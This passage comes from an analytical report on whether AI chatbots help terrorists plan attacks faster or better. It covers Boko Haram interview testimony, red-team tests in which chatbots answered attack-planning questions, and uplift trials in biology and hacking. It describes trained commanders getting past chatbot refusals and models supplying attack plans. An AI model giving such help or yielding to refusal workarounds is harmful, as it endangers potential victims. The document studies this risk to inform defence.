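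Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the two camps. They argue that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as operational planning. Among ISIS supporters online, they found a good deal of talk about using AI in attacks but much less evidence that anyone had done so. Most used chatbots as other people do, to break complicated material down into steps. Broekaert and Clarke still warn against taking comfort from clumsy early attempts. In their account, terrorists use a new technology badly at first and become good at it only later, after repeated trials and as the technology itself improves. ISIS's use of drones followed roughly this path. Small gains in efficiency can also add up when many people benefit from them.

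The theory that early failures are a stage on the way to success is plausible but hard to disprove, because both failure and success would confirm it. A prediction about timing would make it easier to test, for example that within two years a certain share of AI-assisted plots will involve methods that untrained people rarely managed before.

### Why the count rises anyway

The number of known AI cases would probably grow even if AI made no difference to any plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 plots a year and that investigators discover and disclose half of all AI use. If 10 of the 100 planners use chatbots in the first year, the public learns of five cases. If 40 do so two years later because chatbots have become more widely used, the public learns of 20. The number of known cases has quadrupled, although the plots are no more numerous, faster or more skilful. Wells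 predicted in September 2025 that AI would appear more often in investigations and prosecutions because people would ask chatbots what they used to type into search engines.

The count also depends on where investigators look and whether anyone publishes what they find. Investigators usually find AI use by searching a phone or computer, or by asking the AI company for records. They are more likely to do this after a bombing than after an impulsive stabbing, and more likely now than in 2023, when few officers would have thought of it. Occasionally the company notices first, as OpenAI did when it flagged the account of the future attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Even after a search, the police may hold back the result for a trial, or a journalist may leave it out, as Cook did with Pirkkala.

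Broekaert and Clarke conclude that the small number of known cases reflects how little outsiders can see and does not show that such plots are rare. They are probably right, but poor visibility can make AI look either less or more useful to plotters than it is. The known cases would leave out plots in which AI worked so well that the attacker left no usable trace. They would also leave out the far more numerous occasions when somebody asked a chatbot about an attack, got a refusal or a useless answer, and lost interest. Outsiders don't see this second group because nothing happened, and without it nobody can say how often asking a chatbot about an attack leads to a plot.

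The main problem with the collections is that they contain only planners who used AI, so they can't show whether those planners were faster or more successful than others. ICCT's twelve plots would need to be compared with plots from the same years in which investigators searched the devices and found no AI use. Even then, the two groups would differ in other ways. Chatbot users are probably younger on average, and Cook reports that about a third of the people arrested for terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Teenagers tend to have little money, no car and parents at home, all of which affect how long a plot takes and who notices it. If AI users were quicker or slower, the difference might be due only to their age.

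A detailed record from one planner's phone could be more informative than a longer list of cases. If investigators published a timeline that showed the chatbot questions alongside the phone's web searches, messages and purchases, researchers could see whether the planner had looked for an answer elsewhere first, how long he had been stuck, and whether he took the next step soon after the chatbot replied. The Palm Springs complaint comes closest to this, with one dated session and one dated visit. Less information is public for the other five cases.

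## What former Boko Haram members say AI replaced

People who were in an armed group when it started using chatbots can at least say what they think changed, while police files rarely show how a planner would have managed without AI. Boko Haram, which has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the ISIS network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of both factions by Antonia Juelich, who researches technology and terrorism. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine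 reports.

Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the latest in mid-2025. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates probably refer to the events the interviewees described. Juelich told AFP that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one man could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The testimony is therefore about chatbots that were much less capable than today's and had different safeguards.

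### Who was allowed to ask

Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives linked to ISIS held repeated training sessions on using chatbots between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and remained available for questions. JAS received training from other jihadist contacts. According to HSToday, both factions then created special units to put questions to the chatbots, and most ordinary fighters had to send their questions through a commander or a unit member and wait for the answer.

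The units had between five and 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post reprinted as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). The article also reports that the units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers.

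Boko Haram members used AI for weapons and explosives, tactics, logistics, the group's security and reviews of past attacks. They used it for whatever problems came up, many of them mundane, which is why Juelich calls it an "operational assistant" in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Time saved

The published testimony contains little about time. Small Wars Journal reports that members valued AI for making planning faster and more accurate, but none of the former fighters quoted in the press says how long a task took before and after they used AI. They talk about bigger explosions and fewer losses. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), terrorism researcher Graig Klein also expects AI to help such groups process information and plan attacks more quickly. His expectation is reasonable,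 but it isn't a measurement of the time saved.

The way the factions organised access to AI may have slowed them somewhat. A fighter who has to send his question through a commander waits longer than one who can ask on his own phone, though perhaps not as long as one who has to find an expert.

Members also described asking for tactical advice during operations. A quick answer could matter a great deal then, but because the attack has already begun, it does not reduce the time available to prevent it.

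### Mistakes avoided

"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, in the clearest statement in the published interviews of what AI replaced. Other accounts of bomb-making fit this. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot when they ran into a problem, according to Dominican Republic Post. Members also said AI had helped them build bombs in ways that reduced casualties among their own people, ASIS International reports. If so, the gain may grow over time, because a group that loses fewer bomb-makers keeps more of their experience.

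Avoiding failed experiments would help a covert cell stay undetected, because an accidental explosion in a rented flat brings the police. ISWAP doesn't face that risk in a camp it controls, where nobody would report the explosion. In the version of Kaplan's model that counts steps instead of days, a failed test is one of the riskiest steps a cell can take, so advice that made it unnecessary could matter more than weeks saved on reading.

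Former members may be crediting AI with some lessons they learned from experience. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that AI then helped it learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes more sense. Losing nearly a third of the force would have made most commanders reconsider even without AI. AI may have suggested the smaller units, or it may have supported what the commanders already suspected.

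### Expertise replaced

AI came closest to replacing an expert when fighters captured weapons they did not recognise. They used chatbots to identify the weapons and learn how to operate and maintain them. Previously they would have needed a manual or somebody who knew the weapon. An armed group can't easily train specialists in advance because it can't choose which weapons it captures.

AI's effect on bomb-making is harder to judge. A former JAS commander said the group had learned from AI how to make its explosions more powerful, and eNCA reports that chatbots also introduced new types of device. But the people asking were often already bomb-makers. HSToday's fuller quotation of the commander includes the words "but then they studied it", which suggests that the improvement took the group's own work as well as AI's advice.

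AI seems to have expanded what these specialists could do more than it replaced them. An engineer who understands one kind of weapon can ask sensible questions about another and might notice a bad answer. Klein likewise describes AI as strengthening a group's existing capabilities, and CSIS expects the overall effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

AI reduced the factions' need for one kind of instructor, but they needed another kind to teach them to use the chatbots well. ISIS sent people to Nigeria to train commanders. Part of the training dealt with the chatbots' refusals, and a former commander said the men with "extensive training" were the ones who got past them.

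Neither faction got every weapon it was interested in, even with access to a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the group may never have seriously tried to obtain such weapons.

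Google disputes that its chatbot gave much help. A spokesman said the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to excerpts from The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which does not cover other companies' models. But users who are grateful for an answer can misjudge how much it helped them.

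### The motorcycle jumps

In one episode, a chatbot's advice did not replace dangerous practice. ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base but could not get past the trench around it. Some had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, so they asked a chatbot how to do the same. They then practised, and one told Juelich that "the next time we attacked, we could jump". According to The Decoder, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump, which means more than two-thirds died if no one else tried.

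The riders made their training more dangerous than it had to be by filling the practice trenches with broken glass and fire, according to Dexter Ingram's retelling in *The Handler Was the App*. Ingram, who used to lead the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, adds that they later took the base. Some of the 18 may therefore have died because of the way they trained, and more might have died without the chatbot's advice. Even so, its explanation clearly did not enable a rider to make the jump on the first attempt.

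The episode is an example of the skill effect, since the group did something it had failed to do before. But the group got the idea from a film, got instructions from a chatbot and developed the ability through practice, and nobody can say how much the instructions contributed. The instructions probably also lengthened the preparations, because without a plausible way across the trench, the commanders might have attacked somewhere else sooner or given up on the base.

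### Tacit knowledge

Riders cannot learn such a jump from a description because much of what they need to know is tacit. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Michael Kenney, an American political scientist who has studied drug traffickers and militants, used the Greek terms techne and mētis to explain why this matters for terrorism. Techne is technical knowledge that people can write down, such as a list of parts or a sequence of steps. Mētis is tacit knowledge that people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular setting. Kenney argued that the internet spreads techne well but mētis poorly, so militants who learn from online manuals still lack much of what an attack requires.

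Kenney was writing about manuals and websites. Juelich told AFP that the step-by-step instructions and "being able to ask specific questions" are new with chatbots. Manuals already gave step-by-step instructions, so the ability to ask questions is the more important difference.

Chatbots can adapt their answers, so they help most when a step goes wrong, as Kempkey and colleagues noted, or when a manual requires tools, materials or abilities that the reader lacks.

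This works only if the user can describe the problem. An experienced bomb-maker knows which details matter, while a beginner may leave out an important one because he hasn't noticed it. Chatbots that accept photographs make this easier, but the user still has to photograph the right thing. A beginner is also less able to recognise a wrong answer, and may not discover a mistake with explosives until it injures him.

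Asking a chatbot questions helps much less with physical skills. A rider can ask about speed and distance, but he has to ride to learn how the machine feels as it leaves the ground. Shooting under stress and staying calm near a guard also take practice. Nor can a chatbot tell a commander which soldiers at a particular base are careless at night unless someone has watched them. For local knowledge, both factions have agents who live as farmers, traders or artisans and pass on what they see, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*.

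Kenney's argument therefore still holds for physical and local know-how, but it is weaker for troubleshooting. The Boko Haram testimony suggests that people with some practical experience gain the most, because they can ask good questions and test the answers. It can't show how much a complete beginner would gain, since the factions gave the job to specialists. Experiments with novices address that question more directly.

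### How far to trust the testimony

There are good reasons to take the interviews seriously. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and told France 24 that getting people to talk about this took a lot of trust-building. Members of two rival factions, trained by different contacts, gave similar accounts of special units and restricted access, so one commander can't have invented the whole story. Earlier research relied mostly on militants' online posts, where propaganda is much easier to see than practical uses of AI, such as asking about a jammed weapon.

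But the interviewees were recalling events from a year or more earlier. Former members may exaggerate how advanced their group was, or credit AI with something a comrade worked out. They also can't know what would have happened without AI. Ingram calls the study "field testimony, not server logs" and notes that it contains no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal.

HSToday reports that the study does not claim that it measured the improvement or that AI made possible any attack that was otherwise out of reach. ASIS International quotes a seemingly stronger passage about coordinated drone attacks at several sites that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". That passage compares several AI-assisted improvements with just one of them, rather than comparing groups with and without AI.

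Other records could test some of the claims. If AI made ISWAP's bombs more powerful, each device should have caused more damage after the training began, and the increase should have been larger than for similar groups without training. AI companies might also be able to match the interviewees' accounts to conversations on their servers. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers, and that nobody has a safe way to combine it.

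### An army to hold off, not a cell to find

Even if all the testimony is accurate, it is weak evidence of how much time police in a city would lose. A covert cell depends on the authorities not knowing it exists, whereas the Nigerian army already knows that ISWAP exists and intends to attack. The army has to work out which base is next and defend it. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025), a report on ISWAP's resurgence, describes Nigeria's responses as "largely reactive" and calls for stronger military capacity and work on the causes of recruitment. Where the army struggles to act on the warnings it already gets, losing a few days' warning may make little difference.

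Faster planning could still do harm in such a war by letting the same fighters attack more often. Most terrorists in European or American cities attack only once, so this matters less there. The interviews published so far don't show whether ISWAP or JAS attacked more often after adopting AI.

Control of territory also made much of the factions' AI use possible. They could gather dozens of leaders around a projector, staff a permanent unit and lose 18 men in training without a neighbour or a hospital alerting the police. Each faction also has its own police service, whose agents collect intelligence in surrounding communities to protect the group. A cell in a European city has none of these protections and would probably attract attention long before it lost that many members.

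Such a cell could still get some of the same coaching remotely, since ISIS also trained ISWAP members online. But its members would then be in contact with ISIS operatives, whom intelligence services work hard to monitor. START's figures suggest that lone attackers do best without such contact, so a planner who sought this training would give up some of the protection of isolation.

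## Tests of chatbots and experiments with people

Former Boko Haram members could only guess how they would have managed without AI. An experimenter can measure the difference AI makes by giving it to half of a group and withholding it from the other half. Several research teams have done this, mostly with tasks unlike preparing an ordinary attack. In the simpler tests that make headlines, a researcher poses as an attacker and records the chatbot's answers.

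### What chatbots will answer

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots on 18 violent scenarios and analysed 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half of the time.

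Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026) reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Claude refused in 68 per cent of cases and Snapchat's My AI in 54 per cent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) counted any actionable information as help, and some of it was maps of school campuses, which many schools publish themselves. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour but still alarming.

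Tech Against Terrorism used a stricter standard in its July 2026 benchmark. It put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models and counted an answer as uplift only if it went beyond what a web search easily finds. About a third of the answers met that standard, and 57 per cent were full refusals. The organisation regards the result as a minimum because the questions were all in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list, and because a real user could ask follow-up questions.

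By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". This standard is sensible for a safety test, since one answer may be all an attacker needs, but a model can refuse hundreds of requests and still fail. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often a planner would get help.

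The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, came closest to testing the claim about time. In spring 2026 its staff got an attack plan from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, two involving a bomb and two an attack on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. After research, surveillance and interviews with experts, GAO judged all four viable. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, concludes that the platforms turned existing information into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

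GAO measured the hours in its own tests, but the summary describes no comparison group, such as a second team writing the same plans with a search engine, that would have let it measure the weeks or months. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators are practised researchers who had no doubts to overcome and no fear of arrest. They stopped once they had a plan, whereas the Palm Springs bomber attacked nearly four months after his first known chatbot session.

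All three tests measure whether a chatbot will provide the help requested. That matters for the companies that build chatbots, because help can't speed up a planner who can't get it. But a chatbot could answer every question and save a planner no time if he already knew the answers or was waiting for a delivery. It could also refuse nine requests out of ten and still save him time by supplying the one fact he was missing.

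### Plans on paper

Trials that compare people with and without AI can measure uplift directly. Researchers usually recruit people with little relevant knowledge and give some of them AI and the internet and the rest only the internet. Experts then grade the work without knowing who had AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends against using "uplift" as the main label for what such trials measure, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support and lumps different research questions together. For example, whether AI helps people work faster is a separate question from whether it helps them achieve more, and most of the trials were designed to answer only the second.

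RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known trials in early 2024, both on planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with or without an AI model and found no significant difference in the viability of their plans, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 50 experts with doctorates in biology and 50 students. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI also recorded how long people took, though the gains it reported were in accuracy and completeness.

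These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND used models from summer 2023, and both trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic tested its own models in trials where people without expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. It also notes that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people could have changed the averages considerably.

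Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran a much larger trial of a model before its release, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. A second group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. This let the researchers separate the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. In every domain, some plans written with the model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons.

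Amazon's graders also estimated the chance that security forces would stop the planner at each stage. Hardly any other trial considers this, and without it a trial can't show whether a better plan is also safer for the attacker. But the estimates are expert opinions about documents. A grader who reads that the planner will buy something from a supplier can't know whether the supplier would have called the police. The researchers also chose the participants' weapon and target, so the trial could not show whether AI shortens the time people spend making those choices, which Kaplan placed in the first phase of a plot.

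The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a large effect on a narrower task, writing a protocol for a difficult virology experiment. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

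Readers can easily mistake 4.7 times the odds for 4.7 times the success rate, as the news site Transformer did in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 40 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.67. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 3.1, or a success rate of 76 per cent. In that example, people with AI would have been a little under twice as likely to succeed, which is still a big difference.

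The same correction applies to the main result of the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on hard biology problems than novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is also a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The trial involved 57 novices, ten of whom worked through many written questions over two months while the others each did a programming task.

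This trial offers the best evidence that AI can do more than save time. The researchers asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals. The scores of people with AI rose on most of the tests, while the scores of people without it, who could use a search engine, hardly moved. If AI had only made people faster, those without it should have caught up given more time, but they mostly didn't within the hours that the researchers allowed.

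One long virology task was an exception. The researchers gave both groups the scientific paper that explained the method, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58) than the group with it (0.53). Zhang and colleagues think this happened because finding the paper was the hardest part of the task. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result may be unreliable. But if their explanation is right, a planner who already has a good manual gains much less from a chatbot than one who is still looking for one. Bomb-making manuals have circulated for decades, so this would weaken the case for a large skill effect in ordinary bombings.

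The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the result is weaker evidence of the novices' ability than it seems. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that novices sometimes ignored good advice or failed to ask for it, and that they might gain more as they learn to use AI.

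People with AI were also more confident than people without it, and they were overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, they scored only about 0.45 on average. People without AI scored even lower when they were sure, at about 0.35, so AI made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Such overconfidence could lead a planner to attack before he is ready.

### In the laboratory

A written plan is only the first part of a plot, and the largest trial of practical work found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the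 leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Blinded assessors judged the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion about whether AI helped. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. The tasks were so much harder than expected that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

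Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further before they stopped, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

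The trial also measured time, and AI made a clear difference on one task, growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average than people without it and needed fewer attempts. There was no significant difference in time on the other tasks or on the three core tasks together.

Even the six days partly reflect a higher success rate rather than faster work. The researchers compared the average time people spent without having succeeded, counting the whole trial for anyone who never did. A group with more successes will therefore look faster even if nobody works faster. In this task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without it. If successful people finished 20 days before the end on average, the extra successes alone would account for nearly three of the six days. The participants also worked on several tasks at once, so finishing one early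 might only mean they had started with it.

The smaller number of attempts may matter more for a covert plot than the six days, because each failed test could expose the planner. However, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. In the trial they could ask again, but a real planner who quickly orders the wrong things has to place another order, which delays him and gives a supplier a second chance to notice him.

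Participants with AI had less confidence in it by the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which fits the idea that people pick up tacit knowledge more easily by watching someone than by reading. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also treats a lack of skill, rather than a lack of knowledge, as the usual obstacle for untrained people in biology.

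UK AISI gives a higher estimate of how much AI can help novices in a laboratory. Transformer quotes AISI's finding that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That is compatible with the Boston trial, in which four novices with AI succeeded at very hard tasks, but so did five without it. AISI also writes that one kind of biological design work that used to take weeks might now take days. It bases this judgement on tests of the models, not on a measured difference between two groups of people.

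| Trial | People | Models | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023 | No significant difference | Same limit for every team |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students | GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant | No saving reported |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 | Average score 63 per cent with AI, 25 without | Same limit for everyone |
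| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with some training | A model before release | Material gain in one of four domains | One or two set days |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 17 per cent correct with AI, 5 without | Those without AI did not catch up |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2 per cent with AI, 6.6 without | Six days sooner on one task |

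The results in the last two rows differ sharply, even though both trials used models of about the same generation. AI helped novices a great deal with questions on a screen but, as far as anyone can tell, only modestly with laboratory work. Many people who worry about AI and terrorism cite the first kind of result. A plot needs both kinds of work, and for biological weapons the laboratory work stops nearly everyone.

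None of these trials reproduces the conditions of a plot. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and left out setting one up and acquiring materials, the steps that would probably cause a covert planner the most delay and risk. Their participants were not hiding from anyone and could not ask another person for help, so we can't learn from the trial whether AI replaces an accomplice. The trials also mostly concern weapons that terrorists hardly ever use. Someone who plans a shooting or a vehicle attack has far less to learn, so we can't infer much about him from either the large effect in written tests or the small one in the laboratory.

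The models have also improved since mid-2025, so a repeat of the Boston trial today might well find a larger effect. These trials can take months to plan and run, and by the time the results appear, people have begun to replace the models that were tested.

### Speed and quality at ordinary work

Experiments with ordinary work are a better source on speed, because employers care about it and the tasks are safe to publish. They also show that speed and quality are separate results. In an experiment by the economists Noy and Zhang (2023), 453 professionals did short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better. A planner writing a manifesto could probably expect similar gains but, as in the Singapore case, few attacks have to wait for one.

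AI assistance does not always improve both speed and quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, which raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

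AI can even slow experts down. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

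METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the effect had probably reversed. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This reluctance makes such experiments difficult to run, but it also suggests that developers find AI useful.

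The first METR trial gives reason to doubt any account of time saved that relies on someone's impression. Professional developers who had just done the work misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Former fighters who recall that chatbots made planning faster, or officials who were impressed when they tried one, could be just as wrong.

The speed effect concerns people who could already carry out an attack, and they resemble the experienced agents and developers in these experiments more than the beginners. For experienced workers, the measured effect of AI ranged from a slowdown to a time saving of perhaps a fifth, far less than the reduction from days to minutes that Shanmugam described. Beginners gained more, but if AI made a beginner both faster and better at plotting an attack, police looking at his finished plot could not tell how much each effect had contributed.

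These figures could also be too high for a terrorist plot, because a planner waits for money, goods or an opportunity, while an office employee's tasks arrive ready to start. They could be too low for a lone actor, who has no colleague to ask when stuck and so might save more time with a chatbot than an office employee does.

### Breaking into computers

Cyberattacks come closest to being plots without physical steps, so if AI speeds up any kind of attack, it should speed up these. RAND tested this in a trial for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). It split 157 people evenly into groups with and without AI and gave them exercises that included three complete attacks on practice systems. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1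 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Aguirre and colleagues reported that AI raised the completion rate for the easiest of the three attacks by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and those with technical skills were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and the differences in completion generally weren't either, so all these figures are best treated as tentative.

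Another weakness of the figures on speed is that they cover only people who finished. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but the finishers in the two groups may not be comparable. If AI helped some weak participants finish slowly instead of giving up, the average time with AI would rise, and the figures would understate how much time AI saved the others. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

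AI helped novices most on the first questions for each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both. If the same happens with terrorist plots, AI would mainly increase the number of people who get started, many of whom would get stuck later.

Digital attacks also differ from physical ones because AI can do much of the work itself, whereas no comparable agent can drive to a target or test a device. According to UK AISI, models in early 2023 could complete cyber tasks without human direction if the tasks would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. Trials that give a chatbot to a novice will therefore understate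 the threat from a novice who hands the whole job to an AI agent.

Records of real intrusions cover a longer period, but AI's effect is hard to isolate in them. *M-Trends*, an annual report by the security firm Mandiant, gives the median dwell time, which is how long intruders were inside a network before somebody noticed. It fell from 416 days in 2011 to 16 days in 2022, and was 11 days in 2024. Nearly all of the fall came before ChatGPT was released, so AI chatbots can't have caused most of it. Dwell time also depends on both the attacker's speed and the defender's. It falls when security teams get better at noticing intruders, and when more intruders are extortionists, who announce themselves to demand money. Kaplan's plot durations have the same ambiguity, because an early arrest and a quick attack both make a plot look short.

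Lacking better data, some researchers ask experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of cyberattack and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated that the AI of the time had increased the total risk in seven of the nine. No single factor explained the increase. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one model, and AI systems simulating experts supplied them for others. The human experts disagreed much more about how many people AI would draw into attacking than about an attack's chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

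The same uncertainty about the number of attackers applies to terrorist plots. In Kaplan's full queue, a 50% increase in new plots did more damage than halving the preparation time. None of the trials can measure how many people would have tried without a chatbot, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay or persuade them to take part. The trials can show only what people do with a chatbot once they have agreed to try.

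Even the novices' gain in speed, if it is real and carries over, would shorten a physical plot only modestly. It would cut Paul's four weeks of reading and organising to about 13 days, a smaller saving than the three weeks imagined earlier, and would not shorten his five weeks of purchases and visits.

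## AI conversations as warning signs

When someone asks a chatbot for help, the company that runs it gets a dated record of what he wanted to know. In the Palm Springs case, the first such record dated from about 115 days before the bombing. If somebody had read and understood it, the police might have had nearly four months to act.

A record like this could lengthen the interdiction window for Paul, the imaginary attacker, even though his plot shrank from nine weeks to six. If the company notices his first question and reports it, the police have all six weeks to find him instead of only the last five.

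However, the chatbot may replace an acquaintance who would have called the police, and such tips have exposed many plots. An acquaintance also has advantages as a witness, because he knows whether the planner always talks like this and may know that the planner has just bought a gun. But many people who worry about a friend never report him, and some planners have no friend to confide in.

Some people also tell chatbots things they might have told nobody. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened, in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) calls the conversation a diary. If she would otherwise have written in a notebook, using Claude gave Anthropic a chance to report the threat without taking that chance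 away from anyone else.

### What happened when extremists moved online

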